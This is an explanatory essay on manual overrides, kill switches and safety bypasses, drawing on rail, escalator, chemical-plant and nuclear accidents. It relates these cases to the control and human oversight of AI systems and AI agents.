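# Manual override and kill switches in AI systems: control and oversight

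## What it means to override a system or switch it off

A manual override lets a person replace or cancel an automated system's decision. A kill switch quickly stops the system or cuts it off. Lifts, trains, factory machines and power stations have long had such devices. Engineers and lawmakers are now applying the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where the target may be a program running in many places at once. People use these controls to correct a machine that is going wrong, but also to disable a safeguard that gets in their way. The subject's basic terms exist largely to distinguish these two uses.

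### A train and its safeguards

On 7 March 2015 the steam locomotive Tangmere was hauling a charter train from Bristol towards Southend. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes what happened in the cab.

The driver chose the speed and worked the brakes, so he was the *controller*, the human or machine part of a system that decides what the system does next. He was also the *operator*, the person who runs the system from moment to moment. On a driverless metro, the roles are split between a computer, which is the controller, and an operator in a control room.

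The locomotive Tangmere dates from 1947, but its restorers had fitted two modern *monitors*, devices that watch the controller or the process and warn, limit or stop it. The Automatic Warning System sounds a horn before a signal or speed restriction that requires the driver to slow down, and applies the brakes if the driver does not press a button within about 2.7 seconds. The Train Protection and Warning System brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Engineers call a monitor that can act by itself a *protection system*, and both devices are examples. The *overseer* is the person or body that supervises the system, and is sometimes also the operator. Tangmere's overseer was mainly West Coast Railways, which employed the crew and assessed their work.

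The driver of a steam train had his head out of the side window because steam and smoke were blocking the windscreen. He took 4.1 seconds to respond to a warning about a speed restriction, and the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop and call the signaller. Instead he indicated to the fireman, who stokes the boiler, that the brakes had applied, and the fireman released them by opening a valve called the isolating cock. Busy with this, the driver missed a yellow caution signal. The next signal was red. The train crossed a speed sensor on the approach to it at about 53 mph, above the 45 mph limit, and the control unit generated a brake demand, which had no effect because the valve was still open.

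The train stopped 550 metres past the red signal, across a junction that another passenger train had cleared less than a minute before Tangmere passed the signal. No one was injured. RAIB calculated that a working protection system would have stopped the train about 420 metres past the signal, clear of the other train's path.

An *override* is any action by which one party, human or machine, replaces or cancels another's decision. The fireman performed a *bypass*, an override of a monitor or protection system that leaves the process running without that safeguard. The bypass was hard to notice because the horn and display carried on as normal while the valve was open, even though the control unit could no longer control the brakes. Neither man fully understood that the valve disabled both protection systems, not just the one that had annoyed them.

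### Ways of stopping, and what they leave behind

An *emergency stop* is a function that a person triggers with a single action to halt a machine and avert or reduce danger. Technical standards specify how it must work. *Kill switch* is a broader, less precise term for any means of rapidly stopping a system, including a remote command that disables software.

A *dead man's switch* stops the machine when the operator lets go of a lever or pedal, as would happen if the operator fainted. Mainline steam locomotives lack such a device, and British railway standards require a fireman alongside the driver partly to make up for that. On Tangmere, the fireman disabled two other safeguards.

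A design is *fail-safe* if a fault, such as a loss of power, moves the system towards safety. Tangmere's control unit applied the brakes by cutting the current to a valve, so the train would also have braked if the unit had lost power. The isolating cock locked the valve in place with or without current, which defeated both the fail-safe and the monitor.

Fail-safe designs aim at a *safe state*, a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and can be left unattended. Stopping a system does not guarantee a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the Lac-Mégantic disaster of July 2013. An engineer parked a train of crude oil for the night on a slope above the Quebec town, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed,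 which left nothing to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and explosions killed 47 people.

Several other interventions go by the name of override, and they ask different things of the people involved:

- *Pausing* suspends a process and preserves what it needs to resume. Somebody has to decide when it may.
- *Stopping* ends the operation, so that starting again is a fresh decision.
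- *Taking over* keeps the system running under a new controller. It works only if the person stepping in already knows what is going on.
- *Reversing a decision* comes after the act and depends on whether the effect can be undone. A doctor can correct a draft report before anyone relies on it. Unwinding a completed share sale, as Perez points out, is slow, costly and incomplete.

One handle can do more than one of these jobs. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop, because a station is usually a better place to let people out than a tunnel. Passengers may not know this and expect the handle to stop the train. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed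 out onto the track.

### Control, oversight and the stop

Tangmere had brakes and a data recorder, which could show afterwards what a crew had done but could not slow the train. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a similar distinction between oversight and control in general, because laws and standards on AI tend to use the two terms interchangeably.

In their usage, control means the technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight is either review after the event or policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair their effects, and give firms a reason to avoid further ones. The distinction draws on research about company boards, in which control means the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do without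 doing it oneself.

Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm "ultimately requires control". For example, a program may alert a member of staff to unusual behaviour, but this prevents harm only if that person can then limit, change or halt the system. Similarly, red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to expose its faults, makes the system safer only if somebody fixes those faults or restricts the system's use.

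The railway case suggests that control depends just as much on oversight. The recorder channel that tracked the isolating cock had been out of order since at least April 2014, and West Coast Railways did not routinely examine recorder data anyway. The rules required a seal on the cock to make tampering visible, but most of the crew members investigators interviewed had never seen one there. RAIB analysed the only three earlier days for which the company could supply mainline data and found bypasses on two of them. The sample was tiny, and nobody knew why the company had kept those particular files, but together with the crews' own accounts it persuaded the investigators that the practice was frequent. The protection system was sound, but it had stopped being dependable because nobody was checking whether crews left it switched on.

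The distinction between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary, as Manheim and Homewood accept. Inspectors who reject bad parts at the end of a production line are a control if the "system" includes them, and oversight if it includes only the machines. Manheim and Homewood also use the term "active oversight" for people who watch in real time and step in, which doesn't fit well with their own definition. A workable version is that *control* means steering or limiting a system before or while it acts, to prevent failures, and *oversight* means watching, reviewing and correcting its conduct, often afterwards or from outside its operation. An overseer who presses a stop button is exercising control at that moment.

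A broader usage came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, attended by computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Interventions range from correcting one output or halting a process to redesigning the system. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the mere presence of a human is not enough. The overseer needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough causal power to take it.

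Gaube and colleagues treat operator and overseer as roles that one person can combine. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans is its operator, and becomes an overseer when rejecting one of its findings. Gaube and colleagues would class that rejection as oversight, while Manheim and Homewood's definition makes it control. The label matters little, since both papers hold that watching without the power to act prevents nothing.

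Perez objects more fundamentally that oversight is the wrong starting point for deciding how to stop a system. A stop is narrower than oversight because it is a last resort for when ordinary safeguards have failed, and it involves no continuous supervision. It is also broader because it need not depend on a human. A machine can halt itself and only then summon a person, or it can overrule the person, as certified flight-control systems already do. Perez regards the human supervisor as the least reliable part of the system, because people defer to machines that are wrong, overrule machines that are right, and lose concentration when they watch a process that rarely needs them. The concern is greatest for *AI agents*, which are AI models connected to tools and accounts so that they can act in the world as well as produce text. Perez wants the law to specify what can be interrupted, who may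 do it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts, and complains that the EU AI Act's requirement for a "stop" button leaves most of this open.

A stop can work without a human to trigger it, as Tangmere's brakes did. But the case also shows how much an automatic stop depends on ordinary supervision, because it keeps working only if people don't tamper with it, and someone has to check whether anyone has.

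### Four directions of override

**A person overrules the system.** An AI tool marks a suspected bleed on a head scan, but the radiologist judges the finding wrong and leaves it out of the report.

**A person bypasses a monitor.** When the fireman opens the isolating cock, the driver remains the controller but loses a check on his own mistakes.

**A machine overrules a person.** A car brakes automatically because the driver has not responded to a warning in time. Its designers decided in advance that the driver's judgment should not prevail in this situation.

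**An outside authority halts the whole system.** Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway infrastructure, barred West Coast Railways from 3 April 2015, citing safety concerns (*West Coast Railways suspension notice*, 2015). It lifted the ban on 8 May, saying the company had dealt with every action on its list (Network Rail, 2015). That October, near Doncaster, another of the company's firemen bypassed a brake demand to save time. The safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), imposed its own ban in February 2016 and lifted it in late March (Rail Technology Magazine, *RAIB demands West Coast Railway safety review after Wootton Bassett SPAD*, 2016). In June a court fined the company £200,000. ORR (2016) attributed the offence to a lack of procedures, training and monitoring to prevent deliberate misuse of the protection system. An outside halt stops careful crews along with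 careless ones. It works while it lasts, but the Doncaster incident suggests that it may change little afterwards.

The right to overrule a controller can strengthen oversight by adding a second judgment, but review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *f* of its correct results. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, which is lower than *e* only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. In a hypothetical case where the tool errs 1% of the time and the reviewer corrects 80% of those errors but spoils 1% of the correct results, the final error rate is 1.19%, slightly worse than the tool alone. If the reviewer spoils only 0.1% of the correct results, the rate falls to about 0.3%.

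Bypassing a monitor removes the check that exists for when the person is mistaken. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a driver wrongly runs through one red signal in 10,000 and the protection system fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in a million signals. With the monitor bypassed, the figure goes back to one in 10,000. At Wootton Bassett the risk was higher still, because the failures were not independent and the bypass helped to cause the driver's error. The driver himself thought he had missed the yellow signal because he was concentrating on getting rid of the brake demand.

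Even so, designers have good reasons to provide a bypass. Monitors break down, and some give false alarms. Tangmere's protection system, for example, can activate needlessly when the locomotive pushes a train with a coach in front, and the cab has a separate switch for that. A locomotive with a faulty warning system and no way to release its brakes would block the line. The railway's rule book therefore allows a crew in service to isolate a defective system, but only after stopping the train and speaking to the signaller, who is outside the cab and not in a hurry to get the train moving.

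The radiologist and the fireman both had the right to override a machine's decision, as do the pilots, traders, judges and government officials who supervise other automated systems. When does this right make the system safer, and when does it create a new hazard?

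## Emergency stops on machines and in chemical plants

An emergency stop lets one person stop a machine without asking permission or giving a reason. This works well for most factory machinery, which is usually safer when stopped. In a chemical plant, a sudden halt can itself cause an accident, so designers decide in advance who may stop the process, in what order its parts shut down, and when anyone may switch off the automatic protection.

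### The rules for the red button

The general standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2015 edition (ISO, 2015) covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard by the retailer iTeh Standards, lists the main requirements, most of which make sense if one imagines a worker caught in a machine.

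A single human action, such as hitting a button or pulling a cord, must trigger the stop. A confirmation step would delay it, and the person may have only one hand free. The stop must be available and working at all times, and it takes priority over whatever else the machine is doing, but it must not impair other protective measures. For example, if an emergency stop on a crane also cut the current to its lifting magnet, the load would fall.

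The stop command stays in force until somebody deliberately resets the button by hand. The reset must not restart the machine, only allow a separate command to do so. Otherwise, someone who released the button could start the machine while a colleague was still inside.

The standard also treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not a replacement for them. A guard works even when nobody is paying attention, but an emergency stop helps only after someone has seen the danger, decided to act and reached the button. During that time, a roller turning at one metre per second pulls in another metre of sleeve every second.

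How the machine should come to rest is a separate matter. IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines three stop categories:

- *Category 0* immediately removes power from the actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. The machine then coasts to rest or a mechanical brake grips it.
- *Category 1* keeps the power on just long enough to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then removes it. A heavy spinning drum may stop much sooner if its own motor slows it down than if it coasts.
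- *Category 2* brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on. A robot arm may stop this way to hold its position while a worker loads the next part.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the power on and relies on the control system to keep the machine still. A fault in that system may be the reason someone pressed the button, and a stray signal could restart the machine.

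### Two accidents on one escalator

An emergency stop that meets every requirement still needs someone to press it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez, who treats the escalator as the simplest case of a stop, describes surveillance video in which riders pass him on the adjacent staircase for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on. Nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that his family and outside experts wanted to know why the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) took more than 22 minutes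 to make contact with him.

The same escalator caught a woman's clothing on 31 July, and she fell. The local television station WHDH (2026) reported that this time the rider ahead of her hit the stop button. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman who fell went to hospital with a hand injury.

After the February death, the MBTA had run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. Its spokesperson told reporters in July that anyone may press one (Elevator World, 2026). The neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons at the top and bottom as they approach. The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to tell. The woman also had a passenger directly in front of her, whereas the witnesses in February were walking past on the stairs. The two people who pulled at the man were evidently willing to help, so they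 may not have thought of the button or known what it did.

Publicizing an emergency stop can lead to needless stops, which can also hurt people. Perez describes two ways of halting an escalator on the Washington Metro. The ordinary "glide stop" brought the steps to a halt over up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), so that riders kept their balance. The emergency button stopped the escalator at once and could throw riders forward. Metro officials avoided drawing attention to the buttons because they feared that pranksters would press them. They ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

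People sometimes misuse public alarms and stop buttons. The British rail operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its train alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Misuse of an escalator's stop button is hard to trace because anyone nearby could have pressed it. In *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), Maryland's highest court declined to presume that a store was negligent because its escalator had stopped abruptly and injured a customer.

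There is still a strong case for letting anyone press the emergency stop button on an escalator. People can see the danger without training, and a fall caused by the stop usually does less harm than a moving escalator does to someone trapped in it. A more gradual stop would reduce the harm from false alarms, but it would also give the steps more time to pull in a trapped rider.

### Shutting down a chemical plant

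In a chemical plant, cutting all the power at once can be dangerous. For example, a reaction that gives off heat may take place in a vessel where a pump feeds in one ingredient, a stirrer mixes it, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the power is cut, the feed stops, but so do the stirrer and the cooling. The material already in the vessel keeps reacting, the rising temperature speeds up the reaction, and the pressure may burst the vessel. It is safer to stop the feed first, keep stirring and cooling until the reaction has died down, and only then lower the pressure and turn off the pumps.

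Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown, and US law makes room for it even in an emergency. When a court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, it must allow the employer to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner". (AI agents pose a similar problem, since a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent.)

Chemical plants have several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, an automatic system can shut the process down, relief valves release excess pressure, and walls or basins contain what escapes. The automatic system is called a *safety instrumented system*. A sensor measures a quantity such as pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve or switch brings the process to a safe state if the reading crosses that limit. The main standard for these systems is IEC 61511; nuclear reactors have separate rules.

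Most designs are *de-energise to trip*, where a "trip" is an automatic shutdown. An electric current holds a small solenoid valve open, which lets compressed air through to a larger valve on the feed pipe. The air holds that valve open against a spring. To trip the process, the logic unit cuts the current, so the air escapes and the spring closes the feed valve. A broken wire, a dead power supply or a lost air supply also shuts the plant down, so few faults go unnoticed.

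Perez notes that this arrangement is common practice but that IEC 61511 does not require it. It produces more false trips, and each one means a shutdown and a restart, which carry their own risks. Some systems work the other way round, especially where a false trip would do serious harm, such as flooding a room with fire-suppression gas. Those systems need reliable backup power and constant checks on the wiring, because a broken wire would otherwise disable them without anyone noticing.

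The protection also has to be independent of the ordinary control system. If both systems read the same pressure sensor and it sticks, the control system can let the pressure rise without the protection detecting it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' refinery rule, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, requires each independent layer of protection to work regardless of what started the problem or whether another layer has failed.

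Software is another way for one cause to defeat several layers. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant, which press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Perez explains that its makers built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. It was discovered only because the attackers made a mistake that sent the controllers into their failed-safe state, which shut the plant down.

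### The alarms at La Porte

On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, escaped at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. Four workers died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) describes a chain of failures that included a forgotten bypass and a series of misread alarms.

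An interlock, an automatic safety function, was supposed to close a water valve whenever an unloading pump was off or a storage tank was too full. During maintenance that spring, workers needed the valve open to clean the tank with water, so they bypassed the interlock. They ran an air tube straight to the valve's actuator, around the solenoid that should have cut off the air, which kept the valve fully open regardless of the interlock. Nobody removed the tube afterwards, and DuPont's procedures did not require anyone to check for it before the plant restarted.

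In November someone opened another valve by mistake while unloading a truck, and water diluted a raw material. The unit had to shut down on 10 November. During the shutdown, water got into the methyl mercaptan pipe and formed an ice-like plug in the cold weather. Workers tried to melt it with hot water. They also opened valves to a waste-gas pipe to give the expanding chemical somewhere to go, without realising that liquid could now reach the drain valves inside the building.

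Gas alarms sounded 32 times in the 17 hours before the accident. Staff associated them with the repair work and had grown used to the smell of the gas, which people can detect at two parts per billion. The detectors didn't help staff tell an ordinary leak from a dangerous one, because DuPont had set them to sound at 25 parts per million, above the legal exposure ceiling of 10.

Early on 15 November the plug melted, and liquid methyl mercaptan poured into the waste-gas pipe. At 2:51 am, pressure alarms began to go off in the control room. The operators thought that condensate, mostly water, had collected in the pipe, a familiar problem that they usually dealt with by draining the pipe by hand. They did the same this time. Somebody, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves between 3:01 and 3:13. The chemical vaporised and killed the supervisor.

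Three gas detectors inside the building triggered alarms between 3:24 and 3:26, but the operator at the control panel was still concentrating on the pressure. No lights or sounds warned people inside the building. When a worker called for help at about 3:30, colleagues ran in without breathing equipment. One of them died, as did his brother, who went in later to rescue him.

The Chemical Safety Board blamed flawed engineering design and a lack of adequate safeguards, so the bypass was only part of the cause. The alarms detected a problem but were of little use because the pressure alarms fitted a harmless explanation, the gas alarms had become routine, and the people in the most danger could not hear them. If a procedure relies on an operator to order a shutdown, the alarm must work and the operator must be able to tell which problem it refers to.

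### Who may order a shutdown

Sometimes a worker recognises the danger but has no authority to stop the process. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees may refuse a task that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, a right the Supreme Court confirmed in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Refusing protects the worker, but the process may continue.

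California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery rule, in force since October 2017, requires employers to have procedures that let any employee, including a contractor's, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. The procedures must also let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, and let the qualified operator in charge order one. Both the recommendation and the order must be based on a "process safety hazard", meaning a hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious harm.

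The employer must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns. Because the operator can refuse a recommendation, a record is needed to show later whether employees had asked for a shutdown before a fire. Employees may also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days. A California Legislature analysis of a later bill, SB 966, lists the same three kinds of authority and a deadline of 1 April 2027 for employers to put the procedures in place.

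The rule reasonably gives a refinery worker less power to stop the equipment than an escalator passenger has, because somebody who knows one part of a refinery may not know what a sudden halt would do elsewhere. The operator in charge is trained to know this, and the rule requires written procedures that set out when an emergency shutdown is necessary and who does what. The drawback is a delay while the worker persuades the operator. The arrangement also depends on somebody recognising the hazard, so it would probably have done little at La Porte, where the staff thought they understood the pressure alarms.

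### What a bypass costs

Engineers can calculate how much protection a bypass removes. They start with the *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a protection system will not work when the process needs it. A single channel, for example, has one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. It develops dangerous faults that nobody notices at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians find and repair them in a full test every *T* hours.

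Just after a test, the channel is working. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is about λ*t*, as long as λ*t* is small. This chance rises steadily from zero to λ*T* just before the next test, so its average is λ*T*/2. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (*T* = 8,760 hours), the average is 0.00876, which means the channel would fail to respond to roughly one demand in 114.

IEC 61511 grades protection by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For systems that seldom have to act, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.01, SIL 2 between 0.01 and 0.001, and so on up to SIL 4. The example channel falls just inside SIL 2. The standard also sets requirements for redundancy and for the quality of design and management, so a low enough probability of failure isn't sufficient.

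Now suppose the channel spends a fraction *b* of its time in bypass, when it cannot work. The average becomes *b* + (1 − *b*)λ*T*/2. The table shows results for the same channel with yearly tests. In the last row, an operator watches a separate gauge during the bypass and is assumed to act correctly nine times in ten.

| Time in bypass | Average probability of failure on demand | Level |
|---|---|---|
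| None | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| 11 hours a year | 0.0100 | Boundary |
| 88 hours a year (1%) | 0.0187 | SIL 1 |
| 88 hours a year, with an operator as backup | 0.0097 | SIL 2 |

A bypass lasting 1% of the year, less than four days in total, more than doubles the probability of failure and drops the channel to SIL 1. More frequent testing cannot restore SIL 2, because the bypass alone adds 0.01 to that probability, which is the entire SIL 2 allowance. A bypass totaling 11 hours a year is enough to bring the channel to the SIL 2 limit.

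Testing can add to the problem, since technicians often have to bypass a channel to test it on a running plant. If each test takes eight hours, the average is roughly 8/*T* + λ*T*/2, which is lowest when the tests are about four months apart. If tests were more frequent, the time lost to bypasses would outweigh the benefit of finding faults sooner.

These figures assume that dangerous conditions are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is often too optimistic. Plants tend to use bypasses during start-up, maintenance and repairs, when conditions are unusual and people are busy. The La Porte interlock could not have worked from the spring until November, so an annual average would be a poor measure of the risk in those months.

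### When a bypass is acceptable

IEC 61511 allows bypasses because a plant that had to shut down for every sensor test would go through many more shutdowns and restarts, and its managers would have a reason to put off testing. The standard sets conditions for permitting, limiting and displaying a bypass.

A plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. One such measure, listed in the table, is to have an operator watch a gauge. Another is to install three sensors and shut down the process when any two detect danger. Technicians can then take one sensor out of service while the other two keep monitoring, although the remaining pair will be less able to tolerate another fault.

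The plant must set a maximum time for the bypass and any limits on how the process may run in the meantime. Operators need written instructions on what to do before the bypass starts, while it is in place, and before they remove it. Key locks or passwords should prevent unauthorised use of the bypass switches. The same caution applies to "forcing", in which an engineer makes the logic unit treat a signal as normal whatever the sensor reads.

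Operators must also be able to tell, through an alarm, a display or a procedure, when part of their protection is missing. Tangmere's cab had no such indication. If a technician bypasses a sensor through the logic unit, the control room can show it automatically. But the air tube at La Porte ran around the solenoid, out in the plant, and a change like that may not alter any signal in the logic unit. To find it, someone had to keep a list of temporary changes and check in the plant, before the restart, that each one had been removed.

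## Nuclear reactors: overriding the protection system at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

A nuclear reactor remains dangerous for a while after it is shut down. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, can end the chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the heat the reactor makes at full power. That is enough to melt the core if the cooling water runs out, so a reactor's protection system has to start emergency cooling as well as stop the reaction. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators turned down emergency cooling that the reactor needed. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, operators pressed a shutdown button that probably helped to destroy the reactor.

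### Three Mile Island: turning down the cooling

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened. The control rods dropped in automatically and ended the chain reaction. The valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant escaped, over a third of the system's capacity.

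A light on the control panel showed that the power to open the valve was off. The operators assumed that the valve had shut, but the light indicated only the command sent to the valve, not its position.

The protection system automatically started high-pressure pumps, which began replacing the lost water. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and for long periods that day the pumps delivered too little water or none. The water level fell below the top of the fuel, which overheated and suffered severe damage. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

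The operators turned the emergency pumps down because of a reading from the *pressurizer*, a tank connected to the cooling system that holds water at the bottom and steam at the top. The steam acts as a cushion. If the tank fills with water, which operators call "going solid", the cushion disappears, and a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure because water barely compresses. Their training had conditioned them to keep the water at a specified level. Now the level was rising while the emergency pumps added more water, so the system appeared to be overfilling.

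The system was actually losing water through the open valve at the top of the pressurizer. The pressure dropped until water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer. The water level reading there was probably correct, but it no longer indicated how much water covered the core.

Another pair of readings contradicted the operators' explanation. The pressure kept falling while the coolant temperature stayed constant, even with the emergency pumps running, which pointed to a leak. The operators missed this for more than four hours, but their training and procedures had not prepared them for a small leak of this kind. The commission found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The plant's managers and engineers also struggled to work out what was happening.

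The mistake is hard to blame on a weak crew. BTW Media, a technology news site, notes that the operators had performed above the national average in the licensing process. It also describes a similar event in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The same type of valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators interrupted the emergency injection. They later closed a backup valve, and the core survived. Since two crews made the same error 18 months apart, the likelier explanation is the instruments and training they had in common.

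### Chernobyl: the protections that the crew disabled

The test at Chernobyl's Unit 4 on the night of 25–26 April 1986 was meant to improve safety. Engineers wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after the plant lost its electricity supply. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plan was to reduce the reactor to about 30% power and isolate the emergency cooling system so that it would not start needlessly.

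That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this plausible and largely repeated it in its first report, INSAG-1. Western nuclear professionals were trying to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, so they too endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts.

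INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, after two Soviet commissions had produced new evidence. It went back over the three protections that the operators had supposedly disabled:

| Protection | What the crew did | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it from 2 pm on 25 April, with the Chief Engineer's approval | Rules allowed it, and it did not affect the accident |
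| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stop | Blocked it at 12:43 am on 26 April | Normal procedures required this at low power |
| Automatic shutdown on low water level in the steam drums | Failed to reset it to the level that procedures required | Protection at a lower water level still worked |

INSAG-1 had said that the automatic shutdown triggered by the turbines would have saved the reactor. By 1992 INSAG thought this shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner, because it would have inserted the same control rods as the shutdown button.

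### Why the shutdown button added power

*Reactivity* measures whether a chain reaction is growing or dying away. In the RBMK, Chernobyl's type of reactor, graphite blocks kept the reaction going by slowing neutrons down, while the cooling water mostly absorbed them. If the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons and the reactivity could rise. A rise in power then produced more steam, which increased the power further.

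The crew had trouble reaching the planned conditions. After a long spell at half power, xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. At 12:28 am the power dropped almost to zero, for reasons that the investigators never established. The operators pulled out more control rods to raise it again. They reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the 700 they intended, but went ahead with the test.

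By then almost all the rods were fully or nearly fully withdrawn. Operating rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, and the crew had gone below it. They probably did not know how small the reserve was, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and had become unreliable during the test. The operators also thought of the reserve as a means of balancing power across the core, and did not know that the reactor became less stable as the reserve shrank.

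A graphite section hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the operators raised the rod, the graphite kept water out of the channel, which made the rod more effective in normal use. The core was 7 metres high, and when the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

The test began at 1:23:04 am. Four of the eight cooling pumps drew their power from the slowing turbine, so the flow of water fell and more of it turned to steam. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods started down. At the bottom of the core, the rods' graphite sections pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons, so reactivity there rose. The rods' absorbing sections were only just entering at the top, and they did little to restrain the bottom because xenon in the middle had left the two halves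 of the core running almost independently.

The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to insert fully. At that average speed, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to push the water out of the lowest 1.25 metres. The power surged within seconds. The explosion killed two workers that night, and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

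### How INSAG-7 shifted the blame

Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this effect, called a "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency shutdown), in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and said that changes would follow, but made none. INSAG-7 calls it "reprehensible" that the defect had persisted for so long.

Other accusations against the operators had also proved wrong. INSAG-1 had reported a ban on continuous running below 700 megawatts. No such ban existed, although the group thought there should have been one. No document forbade running all eight pumps at once either, though the flow through some of them probably exceeded the limits.

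INSAG still faulted the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and for raising the control rods so far that even well-designed ones could not have shut the reactor down quickly. It also criticised the plant's relaxed attitude to disabling protection. But it now held that it had previously given too much weight to the operators' actions and too little to the design and to weak regulation.

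INSAG did not claim to know exactly what set off the surge. It considered the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but argued that the precise trigger hardly mattered when any of several defects could have caused such an accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that INSAG-7 was still wrong on important points. He rejected its claim that the high coolant flow had made the reactor unstable by letting water boil at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in clearing the operators. If he was right, one of INSAG's criticisms of them is weaker, but its findings about the rods are unaffected.

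### Easy to start, hard to prevent

Modern reactor rules treat starting a protective action very differently from preventing one. The main US standard is IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) sets out what the agency's reviewers should look for.

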